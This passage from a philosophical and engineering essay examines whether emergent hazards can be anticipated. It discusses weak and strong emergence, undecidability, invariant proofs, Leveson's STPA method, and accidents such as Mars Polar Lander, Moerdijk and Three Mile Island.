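The phrase "only by simulation" is also slightly wrong for the R pentomino. Simulating 1,103 steps gives the state of the grid at step 1,103. Establishing that the pattern will never start growing again also requires a short proof that the remaining still shapes do not change, the blinking ones repeat and the departing gliders never come back.

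Thorén and Gerlee (2010), in *Weak Emergence and Complexity*, worry that the definition excludes the systems that made people talk about emergence. A system with recognisable large-scale structures tends to have large-scale laws, such as the one for the glider's path, and those laws look like shortcuts that the definition rules out. The definition might then apply only to chaotic systems with no interesting structure. Thorén and Gerlee suggest replying that the large-scale laws are themselves emergent, because nobody can derive them from the cell rule without simulating. They leave the question open because the answer depends on what counts as a large-scale property.

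Whether a system is weakly emergent also depends on how accurate a shortcut has to be. Thorén and Gerlee point out that if you know an ant is a soldier, you can predict roughly what it will do without knowing its anatomy. If we accept rough predictions as shortcuts, fewer systems are weakly emergent. Engineers often accept rough predictions, provided the errors overstate the risk.

Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that the definition counts a completely random arrangement of cells as weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it. She therefore also requires the state to be algorithmically compressible, meaning that it can be described more briefly than by listing every cell. A chessboard pattern of 10,000 cells meets this requirement because one short sentence describes it.

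The philosopher Jessica Wilson objects that underivability concerns only our knowledge and that the whole is still reducible to its parts. Berenstain replies that some limits on derivation do not depend on human ability. For example, Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms that an algorithm can list will yield every truth of arithmetic, however clever the mathematician.

Her reply supports Bedau's claim that weak emergence can be objective. The extra condition is less useful for safety, because it picks out the states that are interesting to explain, and a pile-up of cars is just as dangerous whether or not it has a pattern.

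### Questions with no general algorithm

Bedau's stronger answer to Rushby concerns the Game of Life as a whole. Some Life patterns, called glider guns, fire gliders at regular intervals, and others destroy any glider that hits them. Together these patterns can act as the logic gates of a computer, with gliders as the signals. Conway proved that arrangements of them can carry out any computation.

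We could therefore use a general method for telling whether a Life pattern will ever settle down to tell whether any computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. If a checker always gave the right answer, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and does the opposite, looping for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can always be right. Mathematicians call a question undecidable when no general method can answer it correctly in every case. No future theory will provide a general shortcut for Life, so the limit at this level is more than a gap in current knowledge.

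A similar result holds for models closer to engineering. A hybrid automaton combines continuous change with sudden switches between modes, as when a cruise controller follows the car ahead until the speed drops too low and then hands over to the driver. In 1995 Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether it can reach a given state. If that state is a hazard, no algorithm can determine for every such system whether the hazard can occur. The researchers also identified restricted classes for which such an algorithm exists.

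These theorems rule out a single method that works for all systems, but they do not imply that any particular system is beyond analysis. We can predict what a lone glider will do by working out four steps by hand, and we know without calculation that an empty grid stays empty. A time limit also makes the question decidable for a given start, because we can find out whether a pattern produces a glider within 100 steps by running it for 100 steps.

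Limiting a system's size also makes questions about its behaviour answerable in principle. A Life grid of ten cells by ten has $2^{100}$ states, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$, so every pattern on it must eventually repeat, and a computer with enough time could answer any question about it. Visiting every state would take some 40 trillion years at a billion states a second. Real computers also have finite memory, so a verifier's usual obstacle is the amount of computation the search requires, which she can often reduce by grouping states or simplifying the design.

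Boschetti and Gray, in *Emergence and Computability*, go further and conjecture that some emergent processes in nature are not computable at all, so even a simulation would miss them. In their thought experiment, scientists add a physical law to mathematics as an extra axiom. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system may have consequences that are true but unprovable. To an observer, these would look like new higher-level laws with causal power of their own. Boschetti and Gray distinguish this case from chaos, where the difficulty is sensitivity to the starting conditions. They accept that whether nature contains incomputable processes is an open question. The program in a digital controller is computable, so any incomputable behaviour would have to come from the controller's physical surroundings.

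### Emergence for every observer

Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers*, dispute Bedau's claim that weak emergence does not depend on what anyone knows. Their observer is a computer that holds a formal theory (a finite set of axioms) and receives data from the system it observes. They measure the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it, so a million zeros contain very little information and a million coin tosses contain about a million bits.

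Behaviour $B$ is emergent for an observer if the information she still needs in order to compute it exceeds a fixed allowance:

$$I(B \mid \text{what the observer has}) > c_I + c_O + c_e .$$

The three constants allow for the choice of measure, errors in observation and the program that processes the data. Abrahão and Zenil call this kind of emergence observer-dependent. If an observer's theory lacks a finite number of bits, adding them means the same behaviour is no longer emergent for her. They argue that weak emergence is equivalent to observer-dependent emergence, so Bedau's claim fails once observers may hold different theories.

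The argument is only partly convincing. The better-informed observer succeeds because somebody has already found the missing answer and put it into her theory, and Hempel and Oppenheim limited the attributes of parts to prevent just that. The measure also counts missing information but ignores running time. A program of a few lines generates the R pentomino's whole history, so an observer who has the rule and the five starting cells is missing almost no information, but she still has to wait for the run to finish.

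Abrahão and Zenil also define a stronger kind, asymptotically observer-independent emergence. A system has it if, for every observer, whatever her theory and however large her allowance, there is a time after which the missing information always exceeds that allowance. This requires the system to run forever and keep accumulating information faster than any observer can make up for. An observer who computes the state at step $t$ can draw only on what she starts with and the roughly $\log_2 t$ bits in the number $t$ itself.

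They give two models that meet these conditions with probability as close to 1 as one likes. In the first, from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, random mutations keep altering a program, and fitter versions replace less fit ones. The information in its output grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of mutations. Ignoring constants, that means 100 bits against the observer's 20 after a million mutations, and 1,000 against 30 after a billion. In the second, randomly generated programs exchange results over a network, and the average shortfall per program grows without limit as the network gets larger.

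A closed machine with a fixed program does not meet the conditions, because its program, its starting state and the time determine everything it will do. A machine with finite memory and a finite service life has a finite history, so some finite theory covers all of it, though perhaps not one that anybody could have written beforehand. A car fleet that keeps receiving new software and meeting new traffic is more like the two models. But the theorem is about unlimited time, so if the fleet retires after twenty years, we cannot use the theorem to determine whether the observer would have fallen behind by then.

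Even if a system did meet the conditions, it might never reach a hazard. Suppose a machine records coin tosses as 0 or 1 for ever. Every toss adds a full bit, so no fixed theory can account for the whole record. But if the only dangerous output is a 2, the machine is safe, because it will never write one.

### Predicting a path and proving a bound

A well-known chaotic rule, the logistic map, makes the same point without any coins. Let $x$ start somewhere between 0 and 1 and change at each step according to

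$$x_{t+1} = 3.9\,x_t\,(1-x_t).$$

The rule is simple and completely known, but forecasts soon fail. Here are two runs whose starting values differ by one ten-thousandth:

| Step | Start at 0.2000 | Start at 0.2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.566 | 0.563 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.095 |
| 15 | 0.210 | 0.142 |
| 19 | 0.918 | 0.363 |

By step 19, knowing one run does not help predict the other. Small errors grow on average by a factor of about 1.6 per step, so measuring the starting value ten times as accurately lets an engineer forecast only four or five steps further.

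Now suppose that harm occurs only if $x$ rises above 0.98. The rule can also be written as

$$x_{t+1} = 0.975 - 3.9\,(x_t-0.5)^2 .$$

A square is never negative, so the next value can never exceed 0.975. This holds at every step after the first, and the engineer doesn't need to measure $x$ to know it. The condition $x \le 0.975$ is an invariant, meaning that once it is true it remains true. In the second run $x$ reached 0.9749993 at step nine, less than a millionth below the limit. The path is unpredictable in practice, but we can prove that it never reaches the hazard after the first step.

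A bound can be derived from a fact that holds at every step, without the exact starting value that a forecast requires. The official deciding about the line of cars needs to know only that no gap will become too short, not where each car will be at a quarter past five. People can therefore anticipate and exclude some of a system's hazards even when its detailed behaviour is weakly emergent.

If harm begins at 0.97, a ceiling of 0.975 does not rule it out, and both runs pass 0.97 at step nine. The proof also depends on the multiplier being 3.9. For a multiplier $r$, the ceiling is $r/4$. If the engineer knows only that $r$ lies between 3.8 and 3.95, she can still prove that $x$ never exceeds 0.9875, but she can no longer rule out a hazard at 0.98. If $r$ can reach 4.1, $x$ can rise to 1.025. The next value is then about −0.105, and if $r$ stays at 4.1, $x$ keeps falling without limit.

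### When the bound is hard to find

One line of algebra was enough for the logistic map. Most systems take more work, because a condition can be true at every step of a run and still fail the check that each step preserves it. Suppose the run starts at 0.2 and the hazard is a value below 0.09. The run never reaches such a value, but the condition $x \ge 0.09$ fails the check because 0.99 satisfies it and the rule turns 0.99 into 0.039. The engineer has to notice that $x$ never gets as high as 0.99 and add an upper limit to her condition. The range from 0.095 to 0.975 passes, since the rule keeps every number in that range within it.

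With several variables, the condition has to link them. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, "the gap is at least 5 metres" fails the check, because a car 6 metres away may be travelling at 20 m/s. If the car can brake at 6 m/s², a better condition is that the gap in metres is at least $v^2/12$, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second. This is about 8 metres at 10 m/s and 75 metres at 30 m/s. The condition stays true as long as the controller brakes fully whenever the gap shrinks to that limit. A line of twenty followers has twenty gaps and twenty-one speeds, and a useful condition may have to link many of them.

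No program can find a suitable invariant for every safe system, because some safe systems have none that a computer could check. Suppose instead that every Life pattern that never produces some forbidden shape had a checkable invariant proving that it never does. One computer could run the pattern and watch for the shape while another tried possible invariants one after another. One of them would always finish, so together they would decide every case, which Turing's result implies is impossible.

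The hardest hazards to anticipate are narrow ones inside the range where the system moves. To find out whether the run from 0.2 ever falls between 0.6123 and 0.6124, one may have to simulate it, and if it has not happened yet, it still might. Unlike a student of the Game of Life, who has to accept the rule as it is, an engineer can often change her system's rule. If she lowers the multiplier from 3.9 to 3.6, the ceiling drops to 0.9, so $x$ cannot reach the hazard at 0.97 after the first step, although it is still chaotic.

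## Strong emergence and the systems-theoretic view of safety

Changing a rule to exclude a hazard works only if everything the system does follows from the rule. Everything in the Game of Life follows from its rule, even when the outcome is hard to predict. Proponents of strong emergence believe that some wholes have properties that would not follow even from a complete account of their parts, how those parts are arranged and the laws that govern them. If a hazard were such a property, no simulation of the parts would reveal it in advance, and no invariant derived from them would rule it out. Safety engineers often call safety an emergent property, so it matters whether they mean strong emergence.

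### Broad's archangel

The classic statement of strong emergence comes from C. D. Broad's *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim quotes at length in *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible* (2009). Broad considers a whole composed of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R. He calls a property of this whole emergent if every whole with the same composition and arrangement has it, yet it "cannot, even in theory, be deduced from the most complete knowledge" of the parts, including how they behave alone and in other arrangements.

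Broad's example is silver chloride. Whenever silver and chlorine combine in the right proportions and relations, the same properties appear, so he says that the elements completely determine them. But he thinks that, so far as anyone knew, nobody could deduce those properties from the elements. He imagines an archangel who can calculate without limit and see the structure of atoms. If the compound's properties are emergent, even the archangel would have to examine a sample to learn them, so the obstacle would not just be the limits of human mathematics. The connection between the elements and the compound would then be a separate law of nature, which Broad calls trans-ordinal because it connects one level, or order, with another.

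If a trans-ordinal law produced a hazard, no one could anticipate the first occurrence. After that, people could state the law and use it to predict every later occurrence, but each new arrangement of parts might bring another such law.

The line of cars is not a case of strong emergence, because Broad lets us use what we know of the parts in other wholes, and a pair of cars is another whole. An engineer can measure the factor of 1.1 on a pair and derive the swings of the twentieth follower. The equations fitted to pairs in the road test did not predict the last controller's shutdown, but they were far from complete knowledge of the cars.

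Broad's example has not held up well either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, his view lost support soon after he published it, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry blurred the boundaries between levels.

Kim suspects that the definition is incoherent in any case. If the facts and laws at the level of the parts completely determine a property, they could not all hold without it, so they entail it. An archangel who never misses an entailment could therefore deduce the property, but Broad says he could not. Kim thinks Gödel's theorem does not answer this objection, because we can give the archangel all the truths of mathematics to start with.

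One way to avoid the problem is to say that the parts determine the property only with the help of an extra law that is not about the parts. Kim doubts that Broad can say this, because he reads Broad as claiming that the parts and their own laws are enough to determine the property, but later philosophers have been free to say it.

### The one clear case

In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain could not deduce what it is like to see red. He also argues that a world physically identical to ours but without any experience seems logically coherent. In our world a person's brain state still determines what she experiences, but Chalmers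 attributes this to additional fundamental laws that link the physical to the mental.

Physicalists, who hold that the physical facts fix all the others, reject these arguments. The dispute matters little for most hazards, because Chalmers finds no clear case of strong emergence other than consciousness. He argues that a being with unlimited powers of calculation could deduce everything else, including chemistry, biology and economics, from all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness. Even if the laws of chemistry do not follow from those of physics, anyone who knew where every atom was at every moment could work out where the molecules were.

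That argument gives an engineer less than she needs. She doesn't know where every atom will be next year, so she has to predict from laws and starting conditions. Chalmers recognises this gap and describes an intermediate kind of emergence, in which the higher-level facts follow from a complete record of the lower level but not from its laws and starting conditions. This would require additional laws under which parts in a certain configuration behave in ways that their ordinary laws do not imply. Philosophers call this downward causation, because the whole acts on its parts.

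Chalmers considers downward causation coherent but does not know whether it ever happens. His best candidate is the measurement of quantum systems, on interpretations that give measurement its own law. He knows of no compelling evidence for it in chemistry or biology.

Without downward causation, strongly emergent consciousness would have no effect on matter and could not cause a crash, because the car's motion would still follow from physics. Losses that consist of an experience, such as pain, are an exception. If Chalmers is right, nobody could deduce from a physical description alone that a creature was in pain, though someone who also knew the laws linking physical states to experience could.

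### Kim's argument against downward causation

Suppose a driver sees brake lights ahead, feels alarm and presses the pedal. Kim's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, starts from five claims that many philosophers would like to hold together:

- The alarm depends on the state of the driver's brain, and that state is enough to bring it about.
- The alarm is real.
- It has effects.
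- It is distinct from the brain state.
- Every physical effect has a purely physical cause.

The last claim, called causal closure, implies that something physical, presumably the brain state, is enough to move the driver's foot. If the alarm is something separate and is also enough, then the movement has two sufficient causes. That can happen by coincidence, as when two people independently throw rocks that hit a target at the same instant, but here it would happen every time anyone acted on a feeling. Kim finds this implausible and gives up the fourth claim, concluding that the alarm is nothing over and above the brain state.

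One reply is that the alarm's causal powers are some of the brain state's powers. A computer program has effects only through the hardware that runs it, and nobody counts the program and the hardware as rival causes. On this account, only one power is at work when the foot moves. Citing the alarm is still informative, because the driver would have braked even if her neurons had fired slightly differently. This is a good answer to the objection that the movement is caused twice, but it gives the alarm no power that the brain lacks, so it provides no source of underivable hazards.

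Defenders of strong emergence more often deny causal closure. This does not contradict the form of modern physics, since its basic equations take forces as an input and could take a new one. But if they are right, matter in brains or other complex systems should move in ways that the known forces do not explain. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin wrote in 1992 that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" for this.

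Kopetz and colleagues, writing as engineers, reply to Kim that the whole and the parts do not compete because they restrict different degrees of freedom. One of their examples is a group of computers that keep a common time even if one clock fails. The size of its crystal and conditions such as temperature determine how fast each clock ticks, and messages from other computers cannot change that rate. But the computers regularly exchange their readings, calculate an agreed time and reset their counters to it.

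Suppose the clocks of four computers read 0, 2, 4 and 9,000 milliseconds past the hour. Each computer, including the one with the faulty clock, discards the highest and lowest readings, averages the other two, and sets its counter to the result, 3 milliseconds. The group's readings determine the value of each counter, which then advances at the rate set by that computer's own crystal.

Kim could accept every step of this. The group acts on a clock only through messages from the other computers, and each message has an ordinary physical cause. Anyone who knows the four readings and the procedure can derive the 3 milliseconds. This sort of downward causation is common in engineering, and it gives us no reason to expect hazards that cannot be derived from the parts and their arrangement.

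### What systems theorists mean by "emergent"

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, takes much of her account of emergence from the systems theorist Peter Checkland. On this account, nature and technology form levels of increasing complexity, and each level has emergent properties that are "meaningless in the language appropriate to" the levels below. Her example is the shape of an apple, which has no meaning in a description of a cell. But she adds that the shape is "eventually explainable in terms of the cells", which Broad denies of emergent properties. She also calls emergent properties irreducible at their own level, which sounds closer to Broad's view. The two remarks are consistent if "irreducible" means that describing the property requires higher-level words, even when lower-level facts explain it.

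A missing word is much easier to supply than a missing law. The specification of a brake mentions pressures, temperatures and forces, and none of these terms means "collision". But suppose two cars are driving along a road, the front of the rear car is at position $x_r(t)$ and the back of the car ahead is at $x_a(t)$. They collide if, at some time $t$,

$$x_r(t) \ge x_a(t).$$

This definition uses only positions. Once the engineer adopts it, she can use the braking force, the car's mass, the speeds and the starting distance to calculate whether there will be a collision.

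Leveson holds that we can determine whether something is safe only "in the context of the whole", and that it is meaningless to call a valve safe without saying which plant it is in. She points out that if a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, nobody would say the brakes had failed.

If the car in Leveson's example is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², it needs about 33 metres to stop. If the driver brakes 40 metres from a stationary car, she stops about 7 metres short of it. If she brakes 30 metres away, she hits it at about 6 m/s. The brakes perform the same way both times, so inspecting the brakes alone cannot show which case ends in a crash. Leveson is right that safety is not a property of the brakes, but it can still be derived from the parts and their arrangement, which here are the brakes, the speed and the distance.

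She also adopts a more pessimistic idea from systems theory. Many engineered systems, she writes, are "too complex for complete analysis and too organized for statistics". This would be a serious obstacle, but it resembles the limits on computation that verifiers already face. It leaves open the possibility that someone with enough time could derive the behaviour.

Kopetz and colleagues define emergence by conceptual novelty. A phenomenon of the whole is emergent if and only if it is "of a new kind" compared with what the parts do apart from their relations to one another. It is of a new kind if the concepts needed to explain it cannot be found in the world of the isolated parts. The definition deliberately does not depend on what any observer knows, so they still count deadlock as emergent.

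A property can meet this condition and still follow from the parts and their relations, because the comparison leaves out only the relations. Kopetz and colleagues hold that emergent behaviour in their systems is explainable in principle, although engineers may be unable to explain or predict it in practice because they don't know the full extent of the system, the exact timing of events or all the channels between components. Even for life and the mind, they claim only that nobody has a full explanation at present.

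Conceptual novelty is also a poor guide to danger. The twentieth follower's speed varies by 6.7 m/s and the first follower's by 1.1 m/s, but both are variations in speed, so by this definition the larger one looks "resultant", Kopetz and colleagues' term for whatever is not emergent. Yet the larger variation is the one that could cause a crash. The common time that survives the failure of a clock is emergent, and it makes the system safer.

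### Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's best-known example of an accident without a failed component is the loss of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999 while landing. In engineering, a component fails when it does not do what its requirements specify. On Leveson's account, every component of the lander met its requirements.

The lander slowed its descent with engines, which its software had to switch off as soon as the lander touched the ground because running them any longer could damage the spacecraft. Sensitive sensors on the landing legs were meant to signal touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. The leg engineers expected this noise, and it was not a fault in the legs. The software engineers had been told that such a signal meant the lander had touched down, and they wrote the software accordingly.

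Leveson and Thomas explain that the software requirements did not mention the noise, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. The software engineers then decided to start it earlier, to spread the processor's work more evenly. The software treated a false signal as a touchdown and probably switched off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Even if the lander had been hovering at that height, it would have hit the ground at about 17 m/s under Martian gravity.

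This crash can be explained without strong emergence, because it follows from a few facts, each known to somebody on the project. Unfolding the legs can produce a false touchdown signal. The software is already running by then, and it switches off the engines once it has registered a touchdown. Without engines, the lander falls. The hazard was emergent relative to the software requirements, which left out the false signal, but it was not impossible to anticipate.

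### How STPA works down from a loss

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method for finding such hazards, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, its internal record of the process's state. Accidents can happen when that record is wrong, even if nothing has broken.

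Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) divides the analysis into four steps, which would apply to the lander roughly as follows.

1. The people with a stake in the system list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is a destroyed spacecraft, and one hazard is that the engines are off while it is still above the ground. The hazard immediately gives a constraint: the engines must stay on until the lander reaches the surface.

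2. The analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their commands and their feedback. The software controls the engines, and the leg sensors provide feedback. The process model includes a variable that records whether the lander has touched down. In a larger system the diagram would also include managers and regulators, since they too give instructions and receive reports.

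3. The analysts take each command and ask when it would lead to a hazard. A command can be missing when it is needed, or present when it should not be. It can come too early, too late or in the wrong order, and a continuing command can stop too soon or last too long. Switching off the engines before touchdown drops the lander, and failing to switch them off afterwards may damage it. The engineers therefore can't solve the problem by removing the command.

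4. The analysts look for scenarios that would produce each unsafe command. The software would switch off the engines too early if its process model recorded a touchdown that had not happened. That could result from false feedback, so the analysts ask the leg engineers whether the sensors can ever signal a touchdown above the ground. The leg engineers could have answered yes. The software could then have been required to ignore any signal from before the legs had finished unfolding.

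This analysis is easier to write after the crash, but the question to the leg engineers comes from the diagram, so an analyst could ask it without knowing how the mission ended.

An engineer who reasons forward from the parts has to work out what the legs, software and engines do together, and then notice that one of the results is a crash. STPA starts from the crash. Analysts can write down that the engines must not stop above the ground without knowing about the leg sensors, so they do not need to derive the hazard from the parts. They need the parts only from the second step onwards, to find out how the hazard could come about. Even if some strongly emergent force could switch off the engines, the analysts could still name the hazard, though they could not find its cause.

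STPA resembles the search for an invariant. The constraint is the condition that must remain true, and an unsafe command is a step that would break it. A verifier can sometimes prove that no step breaks the invariant, but STPA does not guarantee that its list of scenarios is complete, because the scenarios come from the questions people think to ask and the answers others give.

### Models of emergent behaviour

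In her 2026 paper, Leveson treats emergent hazards as something engineers can model. She argues that older methods have too narrow an idea of what causes accidents, because they look for component failures or for deviations that lead to them. She accepts that software and tighter connections between components have made it harder to predict every interaction. She proposes that engineers use a broader model and start building it before they have a detailed design. She reports encouraging results from trials comparing STPA with another method, but acknowledges that few good comparisons exist.

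The risk-management company DNV goes further. Its essay on how to gain justified confidence in complex systems, *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, claims that a systems approach "explicitly models emergent behaviour". It recommends describing every system by its composition, its environment, its structure (the relationships among the parts and with the environment) and the mechanisms that drive its behaviour. According to the essay, the concepts of the systems approach are necessary and, in principle, sufficient to explain or predict what an engineered system will do.

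This is close to the position of Hempel and Oppenheim, whose definition requires specifying parts, attributes and a theory. DNV's headings are a practical checklist for all three. These systems theorists therefore agree with many verifiers on whether emergent hazards can be derived. Their main disagreement is with engineers who examine components one at a time and expect the combined results to describe the whole system.

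DNV concedes that its framework does not guarantee that analysts will find every hazard, because that depends on how rigorously they work. It should probably concede more, since a heading called "environment" leaves room for a ferry, but a car rental company could still fill it in without including one. The essay also notes that the environment contains other complex systems, which need the same four-part description. An autonomous ship, for instance, has to predict what other ships will do. Each of those ships has an environment with more ships in it, so the modellers have to stop somewhere, and the framework has no rule for deciding where.

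### A control diagram is finite too

The same difficulty arises for STPA. A control-structure diagram contains a limited number of boxes and arrows that somebody chose to draw, so it can omit the interaction that causes an accident, just as a verifier's model can. Leveson can hardly deny this, since she writes in her earlier book that all models are abstractions and that selecting the relevant factors is mostly "arbitrary and entirely the choice of the modeler".

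Kopetz and colleagues describe a kind of omission they call a hidden channel, a flow of information that the sender does not know about and the designers have not recorded. For example, attackers have extracted information from smart cards by measuring the processor's electromagnetic emissions, which a diagram of the card's intended inputs and outputs would not show. Kopetz and colleagues conclude that a design model "does not and cannot" take account of unknown emergent effects. That is true of any effect while it is unknown, but it does not show that nobody could have discovered the effect.

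The best reply on Leveson's behalf starts from the fact that a constraint can cover causes nobody has listed. Suppose the lander's software could switch off the engines only if the leg sensors and a separate height measurement both indicated a landing. This constraint would have blocked the false signal from the legs, and it would also block one from a damaged cable, even if no analyst had thought of that cause. The drawback is that a faulty height measurement could keep the engines running on the ground, but the engineers would not need to list every way a leg sensor can fail.

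STPA can also prompt people to consider something they would otherwise leave out. The rental company had no obvious reason to think about ferries. Using STPA, its analysts would have treated the anti-theft device as a controller with one command, to disable the car. That command is unsafe if the customer is entitled to drive. The device issues it when the car moves with the engine off, because its process model equates such movement with theft. The analysts would then have had to ask when else a car moves with its engine off. People on the coast of Washington State could have mentioned ferries, and anyone could have mentioned tow trucks. If the company had let the customer's key reactivate the car, it wouldn't even have needed a complete list of these cases.

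The rest of the reply concerns assumptions that are true when engineers make them and become false later. Leveson illustrates the problem with a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, the pellets that speed up the reaction. They warmed it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Everyone believed the liquid and the catalyst would not react, but they did, and the resulting gas raised the pressure.

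An automatic system then closed the outlet to the flare, the stack where the plant burned off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as intended, but also trapped the gas. The operators had not been trained to start up the plant and could not see how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded. Leveson notes that the safety devices had worked as designed.

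Scientists had originally shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests. Leveson proposes that analysts record such assumptions while they look for hazards, and that companies then watch for signs that one of them no longer holds. At Moerdijk, a change in the catalyst's composition could have prompted a new test even if nobody foresaw the explosion, because the evidence for the recorded assumption came from a different catalyst.

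This makes a finite model more useful, because the people who built it can learn that it is out of date before anyone is hurt. But they can monitor only the assumptions they have written down. Scientists had tested the catalyst, so the belief that it was harmless could be stated and checked. People make many other assumptions without realizing it, and a company cannot monitor those.

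## The case that an open world escapes every finite model

The rental company's device treated any movement with the engine off as theft, and its makers may never have noticed this assumption. Defenders of the open-world view believe that no amount of analysis can find every such assumption, because a system's surroundings contain more than anyone can write down. They argue from the nature of proof, the complexity of power plants, the biology of organisms and the limits of engineering tests. Several of these arguments are sound, but they prove less than people often think.

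### "Every model" and "some hazard"

Say that a model captures a hazard if the hazard follows from it in enough detail for someone to act. Three statements then sound much alike:

- Every model omits some hazard.
- For every hazard, some model captures it.
- Some hazard escapes every model.

If $C(m,h)$ means that model $m$ captures hazard $h$, they are, in the same order,

$$\forall m\,\exists h\;\neg C(m,h), \qquad \forall h\,\exists m\;C(m,h), \qquad \exists h\,\forall m\;\neg C(m,h).$$

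Every model can omit some hazard even if every hazard is captured by some model. Suppose the hazards are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and model number $n$ captures the first $n$ of them. Model 50 omits hazard 51, but model 51 captures it. Every model omits some hazard in this way, yet no hazard escapes every model. Proving that every model omits a hazard therefore doesn't prove that any single hazard escapes them all. Abrahão and Zenil's theorem has the weaker form, since it says that every fixed observer eventually falls behind. The two claims are easy to confuse because "there is always something you haven't thought of" can mean either.

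A hazard is impossible to anticipate only if it is missing from every model that people could have built before it first occurred. Some hazards probably meet that condition. When Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, physicists had no theory from which they could have predicted burns, and early users were suffering them within months. Even then, a cautious person might have kept her hand out of the beam, reasoning that a ray able to pass through it could also harm it. And this one example doesn't show whether a particular reactor or car has a hazard that no one could anticipate.

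### What a proof is about

In October 1960 the American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar was picking up reflections from the rising Moon. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith begins *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with this false alarm. He argues that a proof of correctness relates a program to a specification, which depends on a model of the world. The proof does not show whether that model fits the world. If the model omits the Moon, a program that engineers have proved correct can still report the Moon as a missile attack.

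Verifiers can accept Smith's point. Rushby says that all analysis and verification is relative to abstractions and simplifications, and he wants a separate safety case to deal with what the verifiers may not know. Smith's point is hard to dispute because it is limited. He claims that a proof cannot show whether its model omits a hazard, not that every model omits one. Someone may also know about a hazard that the model omits. In 1960, an astronomer could have told the radar engineers when the Moon would rise.

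### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will have disastrous accidents however well people manage them. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains the two properties Perrow blamed. Interactive complexity means a system's many parts can affect one another in unfamiliar ways that are hard to see. Tight coupling means one event leads to the next quickly and automatically, so people have little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because the failure of its sociology department would not immediately stop the physicists. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

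Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A blocked filter, closed backup valves, a tag that hid a warning light, a stuck relief valve and a misleading indicator together led to a partial meltdown. Each was a small fault of a familiar kind. Every large plant has such faults all the time, and they can coincide in a vast number of ways.

Suppose a plant has a billion possible dangerous coincidences, all independent, and each has one chance in a billion of happening in a given year. The chance that at least one of them happens is

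$$1-\left(1-10^{-9}\right)^{10^{9}} \approx 0.63 .$$

An accident is more likely than not, but any particular coincidence an engineer considers will almost certainly never happen. Downer adds that the same coincidence is very unlikely to occur twice, so engineers learn little from it.

Downer concludes that nobody can predict such accidents even in principle, because nothing distinguishes the faults that will cause them from countless harmless ones beforehand. He is right that nobody could say which coincidence will occur. But a model in which any valve can stick and any light can mislead contains all billion coincidences, so none of them is outside every model. The obstacle is the time it would take to examine them all. An analyst can also start from the dangerous state, as in STPA, and write down "the core is overheating and the operators believe it is covered with water" before finding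 any way it could happen.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson and three colleagues argued that Perrow's account makes accidents look more inevitable than they are. One of their objections is that his pessimism depends on treating redundancy (backup components) as the way to make systems safer. Backups add parts and therefore new interactions, but engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. If a simpler plant had ten million dangerous coincidences instead of a billion, the chance in the example would fall from 63 per cent to 1 per cent.

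This reply undermines the claim that accidents are inevitable whatever engineers do. Perrow still has a good argument about plants that nobody is willing to simplify, and he never claimed that most accidents were of the kind his theory describes. According to Downer, he excluded the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

### Systems without a largest model

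The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen tried to prove that some systems cannot be modelled completely. In *Life Itself* (1991) he defined a class of systems called mechanisms, which includes all machines, and claimed that every mechanism has a single largest model containing everything knowable about it. He argued that processes inside an organism make and repair all its working parts. On his account, a system with this closed loop cannot have a largest model, so organisms are not mechanisms and a computer can model them only in part. Most systems that engineers worry about include people, so the result would matter beyond biology.

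Other researchers have found inconsistencies and mathematical errors in the book. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, dispute two premises of the proof. One is that, in a mechanism, splitting a model exactly reverses combining models. Suppose a system has four states, in which a valve is open or closed and a tank is hot or cold. We can split the full model into one that records only the valve and one that records only the tank. On Chu and Ho's definition, this split reverses combining models only if we can sort the four states into two groups, one in which the valve never varies and one in which the tank never varies. We can't. The open states and the hot states, for example, overlap in one state, so they cover only three of the four, and the other choices fail in the same way. Chu and Ho prove that every finite system with more than three states has at least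 one split that fails.

A defender of Rosen could object to Chu and Ho's definition, which combines two systems by pooling their lists of states. An engineer would normally describe two connected parts by pairs of states, one from each part.

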